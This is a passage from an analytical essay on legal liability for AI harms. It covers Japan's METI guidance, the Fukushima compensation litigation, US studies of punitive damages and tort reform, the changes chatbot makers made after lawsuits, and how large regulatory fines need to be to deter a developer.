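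The court went further in 2021, as Elbalti (2021) explains in *The Supreme Court of Japan on Punitive Damages*. Claimants with a Californian judgment for about $275,500, including $90,000 in punitive damages, had already collected $134,873 in the United States. They asked Japanese courts to enforce the rest, arguing that it was less than the compensatory part of the judgment. The Supreme Court counted everything they had collected as compensation, which left $50,635 to enforce. Elbalti regrets that the court didn't consider allowing moderate punitive awards, as courts in Italy and Spain have done.

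### The ministry's guidance on AI

When METI published its guidance in April 2026, it said companies were hesitating to develop or introduce AI while the law on liability was unclear. The ministry wanted to make the outcome of disputes more predictable and to encourage the use of AI. The guidance creates no new rules, and courts are free to disagree with it.

METI divides AI systems into two groups. Assistive systems, which include most AI in use today, leave the final decision to a person. A business using one has to be as careful as it would be without AI. The developer is seldom liable to people outside the contract if it has clearly explained the system's limits and main risks, because the user is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. METI cites a 2018 case in which a driver followed a navigation system down a narrow, overgrown road and scratched the car. The court rejected the claim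 against the system's makers because the driver should have judged whether to take the road. If users can't easily foresee or control a risk, the developer may need to do more than explain it.

Substitutive systems act without a person's final decision. To qualify, a system must bring benefits that would be hard to get if a person made each decision, and it must generally be at least as accurate and safe as a reasonable person doing the same work. A business that relies on such a system must set up and run the whole process properly, but it doesn't have to check every output. METI bases this approach on cash machine cases in which courts asked whether the bank had managed its system carefully.

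Developers owe a higher duty of care for substitutive systems. They have to make the system as accurate and safe as is reasonably feasible, plan for bad outputs, and tell users where a person should stay involved. For an assistive system, a good warning may satisfy the duty, and it usually costs less than a more reliable model. A developer could therefore be tempted to write in the manual that a person must check every output while advertising how much time customers will save. METI would look at what the system does and how people use it, so the manual alone might not protect the developer.

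### A blade in a bag

In one of METI's examples, an inspection company uses X-rays and another company's AI to look for metal in new bags. The AI detects about 98% of objects 1 mm or larger under specified conditions, and people review the images where its result is uncertain. The process takes half as long as inspection by people alone and is more accurate. In the fourth year, the AI misses a 2 cm box-cutter blade hidden behind part of a bag, and the blade injures a customer.

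The bag's manufacturer is strictly liable, because a bag with a blade in it is defective. The inspection company probably isn't liable if it made sensible choices about which images people should review, used experienced reviewers and checked whether the AI was getting worse. METI also thinks the AI's developer is unlikely to owe the customer anything if its system performed as well as a reasonable inspector and met the terms of its contract.

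Injured consumers are compensated, but the developer's incentive to invest in safety depends on its business customers. Suppose 1,000 blades a year get into bags. An inspection system that detects 98% of them misses 20, and one that detects 99.5% misses five. The bag manufacturer has to pay for the injuries whichever system it uses, so it should be willing to pay more for the better one, and the developer may then find that system worth building.

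This works because the manufacturer has to pay even if it wasn't careless. But if a swimming pool used AI to spot swimmers in difficulty and the AI missed someone, the family might get nothing from the pool or the developer, as long as the system was as good as a lifeguard and the pool had used it properly.

Comparing AI with a reasonable person also gives courts little help with the $50 billion accident. No human employee talks to millions of strangers at once, any of whom might want help with an attack, so courts have no ordinary error rate to use as a standard. METI expects the best AI systems to become the standard as they spread, but that would help only if some developers had already taken the relevant precaution.

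### Proving what went wrong

A Japanese court can order a company to produce documents, but METI expects developers to object that theirs contain trade secrets. The court must then weigh the harm from disclosure against the claimant's need for the evidence. If a company defies an order, the court may accept as true what the claimant says the documents contain, and sometimes the fact the claimant wanted to prove with them. Courts have also presumed negligence in some medical and environmental cases. METI thinks they might occasionally do so for AI, particularly when someone's life or health is at stake.

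Causation may be harder to prove. Japanese courts require a "high degree of probability" that the defendant's failure caused the harm. METI gives the example of a company that inspects blades with a system that is 70% accurate when it should have used one that is 90% accurate. Out of 100 defective blades, the worse system misses 30 and the better one 10. If the better system would catch every defect the worse one does, there is a two-thirds chance that it would have caught any particular blade the worse one missed, which might not be enough to prove causation.

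In the running example, the safeguards would have prevented 60% of a careless developer's accidents. An American court that asks whether carelessness more likely than not caused the harm could make the developer pay for all of it. A Japanese court could decide that 60% was too low and award nothing, leaving the developer no financial reason to buy the safeguards.

Some Japanese courts avoided this all-or-nothing result in cases over Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning caused by industrial waste. In 1994 an Osaka court multiplied some claimants' damages by the probability that they had the disease, which it estimated at 15% to 40%. If the careless developer similarly owed 60% of the harm from any accident, its expected damages would be $300 million a year, equal to the safeguards' value to society. METI thinks courts should rarely use this method, partly because the probabilities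 are hard to estimate.

Shirane and Yasuda (2026) add in *METI Publishes “Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability”* that advanced AI agents may not fit either of METI's groups. They expect that companies will have to wait for court decisions to learn how much care the law requires.

### Consumer group claims

Since 2016 a small number of government-certified consumer associations have been able to claim money for consumers in two stages. An association first asks a court to declare that the company owes something to everyone with the same complaint. If the association wins, consumers can sign up, and the second stage determines how much each of them gets. Because consumers join after the court has ruled on liability, they risk less than they would by suing alone.

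Associations have rarely used the procedure. The first judgment came in 2020 against Tokyo Medical University, which had secretly lowered the entrance exam scores of women and of men who had failed several times before. About 560 applicants later received roughly ¥68 million in total, or about ¥120,000 ($830) each.

The procedure mostly covers money that a business owes its own customers. It would suit 200,000 subscribers overcharged by an AI company, but it excludes compensation for death or injury and claims under the Product Liability Act. A family suing over a chatbot's part in a suicide couldn't use it, and neither could most victims of the $50 billion accident. They could bring an ordinary lawsuit together, but each would have to be a claimant from the start.

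### The AI Promotion Act

In *Mansei Kogyo*, the court left deterrence to criminal and administrative sanctions, but the AI Promotion Act of 2025 adds no such sanctions for AI developers. Legal 500's country guide describes the Act as a framework law that sets principles and requires the government to draw up a national AI plan. The government can collect information, investigate, give guidance and ask for cooperation. Companies' main duty is to cooperate with government policy, and they face no penalty if they don't.

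The government published guidelines under the Act in December 2025. They encourage companies, including foreign ones that offer AI services in Japan, to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) notes that the guidelines are also voluntary. The law firm still advises companies to take them into account, because the Act also lets the government take undefined "other necessary measures" against improper uses of AI. A developer can't estimate how much this power might cost it. The Act wouldn't fine it for skipping the $200 million safeguards, before or after an accident.

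### Fukushima

Japan's best-known test of compensation for a rare disaster is the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Fortune (2022) reported that 154,000 people had to leave their homes and that 37,000 still couldn't return in 2021.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated the plant. Under a 1961 law, a nuclear operator is strictly liable, without limit, for damage from an accident, and victims can't sue its suppliers. The law makes an exception for extraordinarily severe natural disasters, but the government took the view that it didn't apply to Fukushima. TEPCO therefore had to pay whether or not anyone could have predicted the tsunami.

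The law also required financial security of ¥120 billion for the plant, through insurance and an agreement with the state. That was about 0.5% of the accident's total cost, which the government estimated in 2023 at ¥23.4 trillion ($161 billion). The estimate included ¥9.2 trillion for compensation, and the rest was for decontamination, waste storage and dismantling the reactors.

TEPCO couldn't pay the rest on its own. A state-backed body has supplied the money for compensation, and TEPCO and other nuclear operators are repaying it over several decades. In 2012 the state also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO in return for a majority of the votes. Japan's Board of Audit estimates that the state will recover the compensation money in the 2050 financial year at the earliest, or 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stays where it is, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる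 検査院* (2026).

Most victims applied directly to TEPCO for payments based on government guidelines, but others sued. More than 12,000 claimants have brought dozens of suits, according to 张 (2026), *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*. In one suit, 221 people sought ¥2.9 billion from TEPCO and the state. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reported in September that 103 of them had won about ¥90 million from TEPCO, an average of less than ¥900,000 each. The court found the state not liable, following a 2022 Supreme Court ruling.

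### The case against TEPCO's directors

Shareholders also sought damages from TEPCO's directors. In November 2011 they asked the company's auditors to sue the directors, and when the auditors didn't, the shareholders sued in March 2012, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. Any damages would have gone to TEPCO.

In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay ¥13.3 trillion ($92 billion) over the Fukushima nuclear accident. The award is thought to be the largest ever in a Japanese civil suit (Taipei Times, 2025). The court found that making the main buildings and equipment watertight could have prevented the accident and would have taken about two years (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022).

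The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025. The shareholders had relied on a 2002 government earthquake assessment that pointed to a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 metres, but the judges held that the disaster was not foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The judges didn't consider the experts' predictions "pressing data" that called for immediate action, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled yet.

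The company was therefore liable for a disaster it couldn't foresee, while the people who made its decisions were not. An AI executive could likewise avoid liability if engineers report strange behaviour in a new model but can't say how likely it is to cause harm, because a court may later decide that the warning wasn't pressing.

### What Fukushima shows about incentives

Before the accident, the stock market valued TEPCO at about ¥3.4 trillion, roughly a seventh of what the accident cost. Like any judgment-proof company, it had too little to lose to invest enough in preventing an accident. Suppose flood protection would have cost a hypothetical ¥50 billion. Assuming the accident cost society ¥23.4 trillion, the protection was worth buying if it lowered the chance of an accident over its lifetime by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Shareholders could lose at most ¥3.4 trillion, so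 for them it was worth buying only if it lowered that chance by more than about 1.5 points.

But limited assets may not be the main reason TEPCO failed to act. If watertight doors and rooms would have cost only ¥5 billion, shareholders would have gained from installing them as long as they cut the chance of an accident by more than about 0.15 percentage points. The managers may not have believed the forecast. They may also have worried that regulators would close the plant during the work, which could have cost more than the work.

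Tohoku Electric, which operated under the same law, was more careful. It had built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above sea level, and the reactors there shut down safely even though Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi. Unlimited liability was evidently compatible with good precautions but didn't guarantee them.

One accident can't show how much the law affected safety. Nobody knows how many accidents the law prevented, or what TEPCO would have done if its liability had been limited. Punitive damages would hardly have changed TEPCO's incentives, since it couldn't pay even the compensation. The accident is also weak evidence of whether TEPCO was counting on a rescue, because the state set up most of its support afterwards.

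### Other pressures on Japanese companies

Some people argue that Japan doesn't need large damages because companies there have other reasons to be careful. Regulators often tell a company informally what they want, and it usually complies because it will have to deal with them again. A company can also lose customers after a scandal, and its managers can face prosecution if their carelessness kills someone.

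Legal 500 reports that Japan's privacy, competition, telecommunications and consumer protection authorities can give guidance and issue orders, but that formal penalties are comparatively rare. In 2023, for example, the privacy regulator gave OpenAI guidance without imposing a penalty. Penalties could be rare because companies follow the guidance or because regulators are lenient. Informal pressure may work less well on a developer based in California than on a Japanese bank that has dealt with the same ministry for decades.

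Criminal prosecution can reach senior managers. In 2010 a Tokyo court gave a former president of Paloma, a maker of gas water heaters, a suspended prison sentence for professional negligence over a death from carbon monoxide poisoning. Repairers had altered the heater's safety device, but the court held that he should have had the dangerous heaters checked and recalled. An AI developer that knew customers were disabling its model's safeguards might face a similar argument.

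In the TEPCO case, by contrast, the Supreme Court finalised the acquittal of two former executives in March 2025, ending the only criminal trial over the accident, according to TerraDaily. Prosecutors, like the shareholders, had to show that the executives could have foreseen the disaster. The threat of prosecution for negligence is therefore more credible for a known fault that keeps hurting people than for an unprecedented disaster.

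The Harvard law professor J. Mark Ramseyer doubts that Japan's small number of lawsuits means liability is weak there. In *Second-Best Justice* (2015), he argues that Japanese courts are so predictable that the two sides can usually work out what a judge would award and settle for about that much. If he is right, a company may pay for most of the harm it causes without often appearing in court, and liability may produce some of the effects that others attribute to reputation or informal guidance.

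Ramseyer also studied a voluntary scheme that began in the 1970s, before the Product Liability Act. Manufacturers could put a safety mark on certain goods that met set standards, and anyone injured by a defect in those goods could then get compensation without proving negligence. Some manufacturers joined, but many didn't. Ramseyer took this as a sign that buyers often thought the extra protection wasn't worth its price. His inference applies to people choosing a product for themselves, such as a bicycle helmet, but not to strangers whom an AI system might injure, because they have no say in what its users buy.

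Predictable settlements also depend on a long record of similar cases. Japanese lawyers can estimate the value of a traffic claim quite accurately because courts have decided thousands of them, but they have almost no AI cases to work from. METI's guidance may help the two sides agree on who was at fault in a warehouse accident, but it is much less help in estimating what a developer would owe for a disaster like the one in the running example.

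## What studies of deterrence have found

The incentives described so far depend on companies responding to what they expect to pay in court. Researchers have tested this mainly with American data, because liability rules differ between states and have often changed. The studies of class actions and limited liability suggest that companies do respond. Most of the other studies count injuries and deaths, and their results conflict.

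### Four states without punitive damages

In the 1990s, courts in Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington generally couldn't award punitive damages, while courts elsewhere in the United States could. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi, 1998) compared these four states with the other 46 and the District of Columbia. If punitive damages make companies more careful, the four states should have been more dangerous.

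| Measure | Four states without punitive damages | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, 1988–1992 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Facilities reporting that they had reduced toxic releases | 36% | 36% |
| Fall in total toxic releases, 1988–1992 | 32% | 35% |
| Fall in total toxic releases, 1990–1992 | 24% | 14% |
| Deaths from medical and surgical mishaps per 100,000 people | 0.89 | 1.00 |
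| All accidental deaths per 100,000 people | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| Product liability premiums per person | $7.63 | $8.26 |

On most of these measures, the four states did as well as or better than the others. Viscusi also divided the other states by whether companies could insure against punitive damages. Deterrence should be strongest where they couldn't, because companies there had to pay the awards themselves. Those states had 10.8 chemical accidents per 100,000 people, not significantly different from 10.1.

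Insurance premiums are harder to interpret because punitive damages could lower them by preventing accidents or raise them by making each accident more expensive for the insurer.

The four states might also have been safer for unrelated reasons, such as having fewer oil refineries. Viscusi therefore ran regressions, which estimate the effect of punitive damages while holding other differences between states constant. The regressions for chemical accidents controlled for population, income, voting, and employment in manufacturing, chemicals and oil. Viscusi found no significant safety improvement from punitive damages in any of the regressions. One estimated about six more accidental deaths per 100,000 people in states where companies could insure against punitive damages, the opposite of what deterrence predicts.

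Viscusi concluded that courts should stop awarding punitive damages against companies for safety and environmental harms. He argued that compensation, regulation and the loss of customers already give companies enough reason to be careful.

### Why four states are too few

A study can find no effect because there is none or because the data are too noisy to show it. More than half the people in Viscusi's four states lived in Michigan, so the comparison depends heavily on that state.

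The regression for chemical accidents produced a very imprecise estimate. An average state had 665 accidents over the five years. Viscusi estimated that punitive damages that companies couldn't insure against added 13 accidents per state, with a standard error of 154. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 290 fewer accidents to 315 more, so the data are consistent with punitive damages preventing two-fifths of the accidents or increasing them by almost half.

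Punitive damages are unlikely to have an effect that large, because at the rates typical of American trials they add only about 15% to what a careless company expects to pay. If this led companies to prevent one accident in ten, the improvement would be worthwhile, but Viscusi's regression would almost certainly not have detected it.

The regression for accidents that killed or injured someone is more precise. It estimates about 15 more of these accidents per state where companies couldn't insure against punitive damages, compared with an average of 42. The interval runs from about two fewer to 32 more, which is evidence against a large reduction in accidents. But with only four states for comparison, something unusual about one of them could have produced this result.

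### The critics and Viscusi's reply

The law professors Theodore Eisenberg and David Luban criticised Viscusi's argument. Luban's *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages* (1998) lists thirteen errors in it. He told Multinational Monitor (1999) that few businesses are local enough to consider only their own state's law, because they look at every state where they might be sued. For example, a Michigan chemical company with customers in Ohio may run its plant with Ohio juries in mind. Punitive damages in Ohio would then also protect people in Michigan, and comparing the two states would hide that benefit.

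Luban also pointed out that courts reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Even if punitive damages prevented much of such conduct, the total number of accidents might hardly change, because most accidents have more ordinary causes. He added that punishing wrongdoers is a legitimate aim in itself, which can't be tested with accident statistics.

In *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (1998) replied that he had left out nationally sold products such as cars because their makers operate in several states, whereas chemical spills and medical care are much more local. He added that a company using the same precautions everywhere should respond to the average of the rules it faces, which would weaken the effect but not eliminate it. He also objected that the cost of punishment falls on current shareholders, employees and customers, who may have had nothing to do with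 the decision.

Eisenberg's earlier work found that punitive awards were fairly predictable. Viscusi replied that only about 17% of the cases in that study involved product liability, medical malpractice or toxic substances. The statistical model also explained only 12% of the variation in whether a jury awarded punitive damages, and included nothing about how safe a company's decisions had been. A company therefore couldn't use the study to work out which decisions were likely to bring punitive damages. But its managers might know this anyway, since they can see without a statistical model that hiding test results is riskier than making an honest mistake.

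Viscusi accepted that statistics can't prove that punitive damages have no deterrent effect, but he complained that his critics had produced no evidence of one. The four-state study therefore gives little support to either side, though it is evidence against the idea that punitive damages greatly reduce everyday accidents.

One piece of evidence in Viscusi's reply supports compensation. To show that safety responds to state rules, he cited his research with Michael Moore, which found that workers' compensation reduced deaths at work by about a third. American employers buy this insurance to pay injured employees whether or not anyone was at fault, and it includes no punishment. But large employers' premiums rise after accidents, and injured workers can usually identify their employer and claim fairly easily. A person harmed by a stranger's AI agent usually can't identify who is responsible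 or claim as easily.

Exxon helped pay for the four-state study while appealing the punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Viscusi disclosed the grant but wouldn't tell Multinational Monitor how large it was. Luban welcomed the disclosure but said that readers should examine such work more critically. According to Vidmar (*Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, 2004), Exxon also paid for much of a series of mock jury experiments by Viscusi and others, then cited them in its own litigation. The four-state study uses published statistics that anyone can check, and four states are too few regardless of who paid for the study.

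### Tort reform and accidental deaths

Many states have passed tort reform laws, which reduce damages or make it harder to sue. In the basic model, these laws should cause more accidents, because companies pay for less of the harm. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, found that most of the reforms they studied had the opposite effect.

One study tracked accidental deaths, excluding traffic accidents, in every state from 1981 to 2000. It compared changes in states that adopted a reform with changes in states that didn't, adjusting for income, age and other differences.

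| Reform | What it does | Estimated change in accidental deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on non-economic damages | Limits compensation for pain and suffering | −3.5% |
| Cap on punitive damages | Limits awards on top of compensation | No significant change |
| Higher standard of evidence for punitive damages | Makes them harder to win | −2.6% |
| Product liability reform | Narrows manufacturers' liability | −3.8% |
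| Prejudgment interest reform | Limits interest for the time before judgment | −4.9% |
| Offset for victims' insurance | Lets courts deduct what insurance has already paid | +4.7% |
| Evidence of victims' insurance | Lets juries hear about those payments | +2.4% |

Adding up the effects over all the years gives about 24,000 fewer deaths. Rubin and Shepherd explain this mainly through prices. Many defendants, such as doctors and manufacturers of medicines or protective equipment, make other people safer. When their liability costs fall, they can charge less, and people buy more of what they sell. Lower liability can also keep doctors in a state. Rubin and Shepherd cite a study that found about 11.5% more growth in the number of emergency doctors after certain reforms, which could prevent some deaths from injuries. Potential victims may also take more care if they expect less compensation.

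Rubin and Shepherd didn't test which of these explanations is right. Their estimates also depend on how they account for trends. Before the reforms, death rates might already have been falling faster in some states than in others. When Rubin and Shepherd let each state have its own trend, the effects of product liability reform and the higher standard of evidence practically disappeared. The effect of capping non-economic damages shrank to about 2% and was only weakly significant.

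States might adopt reforms for reasons connected with their death rates. To account for this, Rubin and Shepherd ran another check, using the number of lawyers and the share of Republican legislators to predict which states would pass reforms. They estimated that limiting prejudgment interest reduced accidental deaths by 58%, an effect too large to believe. A state's politics were probably correlated with something else that affects how many people die.

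The death figures are also an imprecise measure of companies' conduct, because falls caused 22% of the deaths and drownings 10%, and nobody could sue a company over most of these. The result for prejudgment interest is also surprising, because Shapira and Zingales want courts to charge more of it so that companies don't gain from delay.

Deaths rose after the reforms that dealt with victims' insurance. If a court deducts what a victim's insurer has paid, a careless company may owe almost nothing for an injury that cost $50,000 to treat. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that such deductions weaken the incentive to take care more than the other reforms do. When they allowed for state trends, the effect of merely telling juries about the insurance disappeared. Deductions still raised deaths by about 3.6%, which fits the basic model and was the only effect of any reform to remain significant at the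 5% level.

The price explanation could apply to some AI products. If liability doubled the price of a good medical chatbot, some people who needed it might go without. The explanation doesn't apply to most victims of the $50 billion accident in the running example, because buying the developer's model wouldn't protect them.

### Doctors and caps on compensation

Medicine provides better evidence about compensation itself. Many US states cap the non-economic damages that patients can win, which compensate for pain, distress and other non-financial losses. These caps do not limit compensation for medical costs or lost earnings, and they are separate from caps on punitive damages. They make American awards a little more like German ones, which include little for pain and grief.

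Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied caps on damages that Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted between 2003 and 2005. They used a standard set of indicators for preventable harm to compare changes in hospital injuries in these states with changes in states that didn't adopt caps. Injuries rose in the states with caps.

Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed an early version of the study for the legal website Jotwell in 2015. That version used 26 comparison states and found that reported injuries gradually rose by 10% to 15%, while deaths didn't noticeably rise. The published version makes the more cautious claim that certain non-fatal injuries became more common.

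Engstrom found the result surprising because doctors bear so little of the cost of their mistakes. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligent care make a claim, and about one in six valid claims results in no payment. Nearly all doctors have insurance, and their premiums usually don't depend on their own records. If a change in damages can still affect patient safety, an AI developer that pays its own damages might respond more strongly than doctors do. But the injury figures come from hospital bills, which miss some injuries, and Zabinski and Black acknowledge that another change in health care could have caused the increase in injuries.

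*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) found much smaller effects. It used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008 to measure hospital deaths, childbirth injuries, avoidable hospital stays and cancer screening. Caps on non-economic damages made no significant difference to any of them. For hospital deaths from certain conditions, the confidence interval allows for at most about a 2% benefit from leaving damages uncapped.

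They think this is because courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors do, so a doctor who follows common practice shouldn't owe anything, however high damages are. Higher damages may lead doctors to do a little more in case a court misjudges common practice, but they don't raise the standard doctors have to meet.

Frakes and Jena looked at states that had switched from judging doctors by local customs to judging them by national ones. The quality of care improved substantially where the new standard was stricter, and didn't fall where it was more lenient. The standard doctors were held to apparently mattered more than how much they had to pay.

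Judging negligence by industry custom could be a serious problem for claims against AI developers. If no developer buys the $200 million safeguards in the running example, going without them is the industry's custom. A court that follows custom would then find nobody negligent, and the safeguards would save a developer nothing instead of $500 million a year. Punitive damages wouldn't help, because the court would have found no wrongdoing to punish. A court that applied the Hand formula instead would find all the developers negligent.

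### What the wider medical research adds

In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 findings about tort reform and medicine. They conclude that caps on non-economic damages generally reduce claims and health spending, attract doctors, and don't make patients worse off. In their view, doctors had been providing some treatment mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

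Studies of how caps on non-economic damages affect patient safety have had mixed results. Outside childbirth, most found no clear effect. Two found fewer accidental deaths, while one found more deaths from medical complications, and Zabinski and Black found more non-fatal injuries. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge in their review that a study may find no effect because its estimates are imprecise. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals have an interest in lower damages.

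Fewer studies have examined caps on punitive damages. Two studies found no effect on childbirth complications, while another found more injuries to mothers or babies during delivery. Claimants rarely win punitive damages against doctors, so a cap may not change what most doctors expect to pay.

Limits on joint and several liability, the rule that lets a patient collect the whole award from any one defendant, seem to have made childbirth safer. Courtemanche and Garuccio report six findings of better outcomes after states adopted such limits, three of no clear effect and none of worse outcomes. A possible reason is that doctors could no longer expect the hospital to pay their share.

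This weakens the case for letting victims collect full compensation from one company, as German law does and as Nguyen and colleagues recommend for AI. Victims are more likely to be paid under that rule, but a small company that deploys a model may take less care if it expects the developer to pay.

### Comparing whole countries

None of these studies compares the United States with Germany or Japan. If household robots injured fewer people in Germany, the reason might be that European rules require more testing before sale, that Germans use the robots less, or that hospitals there record injuries differently. Viscusi could adjust for some of the differences between the four states without punitive damages and the rest, but that kind of adjustment is impossible with three countries and dozens of differences.

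Health insurance affects who sues. An American without insurance may have to sue to pay for an operation after a robot breaks his arm. A German's health insurer pays the hospital and can then try to recover the cost from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may therefore pay for the operation even if the patient never goes to court, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of its incentive to invest in safety.

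The cost of suing also differs between countries. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, and an injured person's lawyer often works for a share of the winnings. In Germany the loser has to pay much of the winner's costs, which discourages people with uncertain claims from suing. Japanese courts charge higher filing fees for larger claims, so suing over a very large loss is expensive from the start.

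Rubin and Shepherd cite an old estimate that the tort system cost 2.3% of national income in the United States, compared with an average of 0.9% in developed countries. Much of that money went to lawyers and administration, and some paid medical bills that public insurance would have covered elsewhere, so American companies did not necessarily have two and a half times the incentive to be careful.

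New Zealand and Quebec made larger changes than any American state, largely replacing lawsuits over car accidents with compensation that doesn't depend on fault. According to Jotwell's review, some researchers found a marked increase in road deaths afterwards. Others, who studied no-fault laws in American states, found no effect. The increase suggests that liability for ordinary compensation can make people more careful. But the evidence comes from drivers, and a company that spends months deciding whether to release a model may respond differently.

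### One model in three countries

Luban's objection to comparing states is even more relevant to AI. A developer usually sells the same model in the United States, Germany and Japan, so any safeguards it built into the model because of American lawsuits would also protect people in Germany and Japan, which do not have punitive damages. A researcher who compared accident rates would find no difference between the countries and might wrongly conclude that American liability had no effect.

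To extend the running example with invented shares, suppose 60% of the expected harm is in the United States, where a strictly liable developer would pay for 80% of it. The rest is in countries where it would pay for half. On average it pays for 68%, so the safeguards save it $204 million of the $300 million a year they are worth to society, and it buys them for everyone. If it sold only in the other countries, the safeguards would save it half of their value, or $150 million, so it wouldn't buy them.

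Weak liability abroad can likewise leave Americans less protected. If only half the expected harm is in the United States, the developer pays for 65% of the total on average. The safeguards then save it $195 million, which is less than they cost, so it doesn't buy them, even though liability in American courts would have made them worth buying if the model were sold only in the United States.

Developers can also treat countries differently, for example by releasing a feature later in Europe or showing American teenagers a warning that Japanese teenagers don't see. American lawsuits are therefore most likely to help people elsewhere when the precaution is part of the model's training or when a separate version would cost more than it saved. Some foreign victims may be able to sue in the United States, but American courts often leave such cases to the courts of the country where the injury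 happened.

### What chatbot developers changed after lawsuits

Character.AI and OpenAI both announced changes soon after parents sued them over teenagers' suicides.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI. The company announces new protections for users under 18 and a notice after an hour of use. |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue OpenAI. The company says it will add parental controls and improve ChatGPT's responses to people in crisis. |
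| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, begins an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots. |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and Raine's father testify in the Senate. OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages. |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI releases its parental controls. |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. |
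| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. |

The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes. A company that ignores a danger after a family has described it in court would find it very hard to claim later that it didn't know. Both families also asked for punitive damages, which gave the companies another reason to show that they took the problem seriously.

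But the dates alone can't show how much the lawsuits mattered. The deaths were in the news, and parents might have stopped their children from using the products. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for teenagers came a year after Garcia sued and only 16 days after California's law. The company had introduced a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line shortly before it announced its other changes in October 2024. Meta restricted how its chatbots talked to teenagers in August 2025 after a news report about its internal rules, which suggests that bad publicity can be enough to make a company change its products.

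A better test would look at when competitors made similar changes. If companies that had not been sued added parental controls only after courts allowed the first claims to proceed, that would be good evidence for deterrence. If they added the controls as soon as the deaths became public, it would be harder to separate fear of lawsuits from concern about their reputation or about children.

It would also matter whether the new features worked. A parental control that few parents turn on may help a company in court without protecting many teenagers. All these changes came after someone had died. If parental controls were worth their cost all along, their late arrival suggests that the threat of liability was too weak or that the companies underestimated the danger.

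These cases support the idea that American lawsuits can benefit people elsewhere. OpenAI didn't restrict its parental controls to American families, so parents in Germany and Japan could use them too.

### Too few disasters to study

The studies of hospitals and chemical plants used data on thousands of injuries, but accidents like the one in the running example are too rare to study that way. Suppose five developers operated for ten years without the safeguards, each with a 1% chance of an accident every year. The chance that none of them would have an accident is 60%. If all five had bought the safeguards, it would be 82%. Ten years without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence that liability had made developers careful.

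Researchers would need about 3,000 years of operation with the safeguards and another 3,000 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With ten developers in each group, this would take 300 years. The models would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers replace them every few months.

Researchers could study precautions instead of accidents. For example, they could measure whether developers test models for longer after a court increases their liability, or whether they spend more on preventing theft of model weights. Akey and Appel similarly measured how often plants changed their production processes to reduce pollution. Such a study could show fairly quickly whether developers respond to liability, but not whether the extra precautions would prevent a $50 billion accident.

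## Regulatory fines and public enforcement

If the law requires certain safeguards, a regulator can fine a developer for leaving them out, even if its model has never harmed anyone. Such a penalty is act-based, while a harm-based penalty applies only after harm has happened.

Like damages, a harm-based penalty is limited by what the developer can pay. In the running example, a developer with $15 billion in assets causes a $50 billion accident. Damages alone would exhaust those assets, so any fine the state collected would leave less for the victims.

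### How large an act-based fine has to be

With $15 billion in assets, a strictly liable developer saves $90 million a year by buying safeguards that cost $200 million. It needs another $110 million a year of incentive. If the regulator detects missing safeguards half the time, a yearly fine of F costs the developer F/2 on average, so the fine closes the gap when

F/2 ≥ $110 million, or F ≥ $220 million.

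That is about 1.5% of the developer's assets, so it could pay.

| Chance that the regulator detects the omission | Yearly fine needed alongside strict liability | Yearly fine needed without any liability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $110 million | $200 million |
| 50% | $220 million | $400 million |
| 25% | $440 million | $800 million |
| 10% | $1.1 billion | $2 billion |

The last column covers disasters that would leave no working courts. The prospect of paying damages does nothing to prevent such disasters, but a fine for skipping the safeguards works as well as it does for any other risk.

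A rule that binds every developer also reduces competitive pressure. A startup may refuse to delay its model for fear that rivals who don't wait will put it out of business. It loses much less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too, though the rule doesn't help against rivals in countries where it doesn't apply.

### Combining regulation and liability

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives two reasons to prefer liability and two to prefer regulation. Companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to them. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while a regulator has to check careful companies too. Regulation does better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit. Both are true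 of many AI harms, but developers also know far more about their models than any government does, which favors liability.

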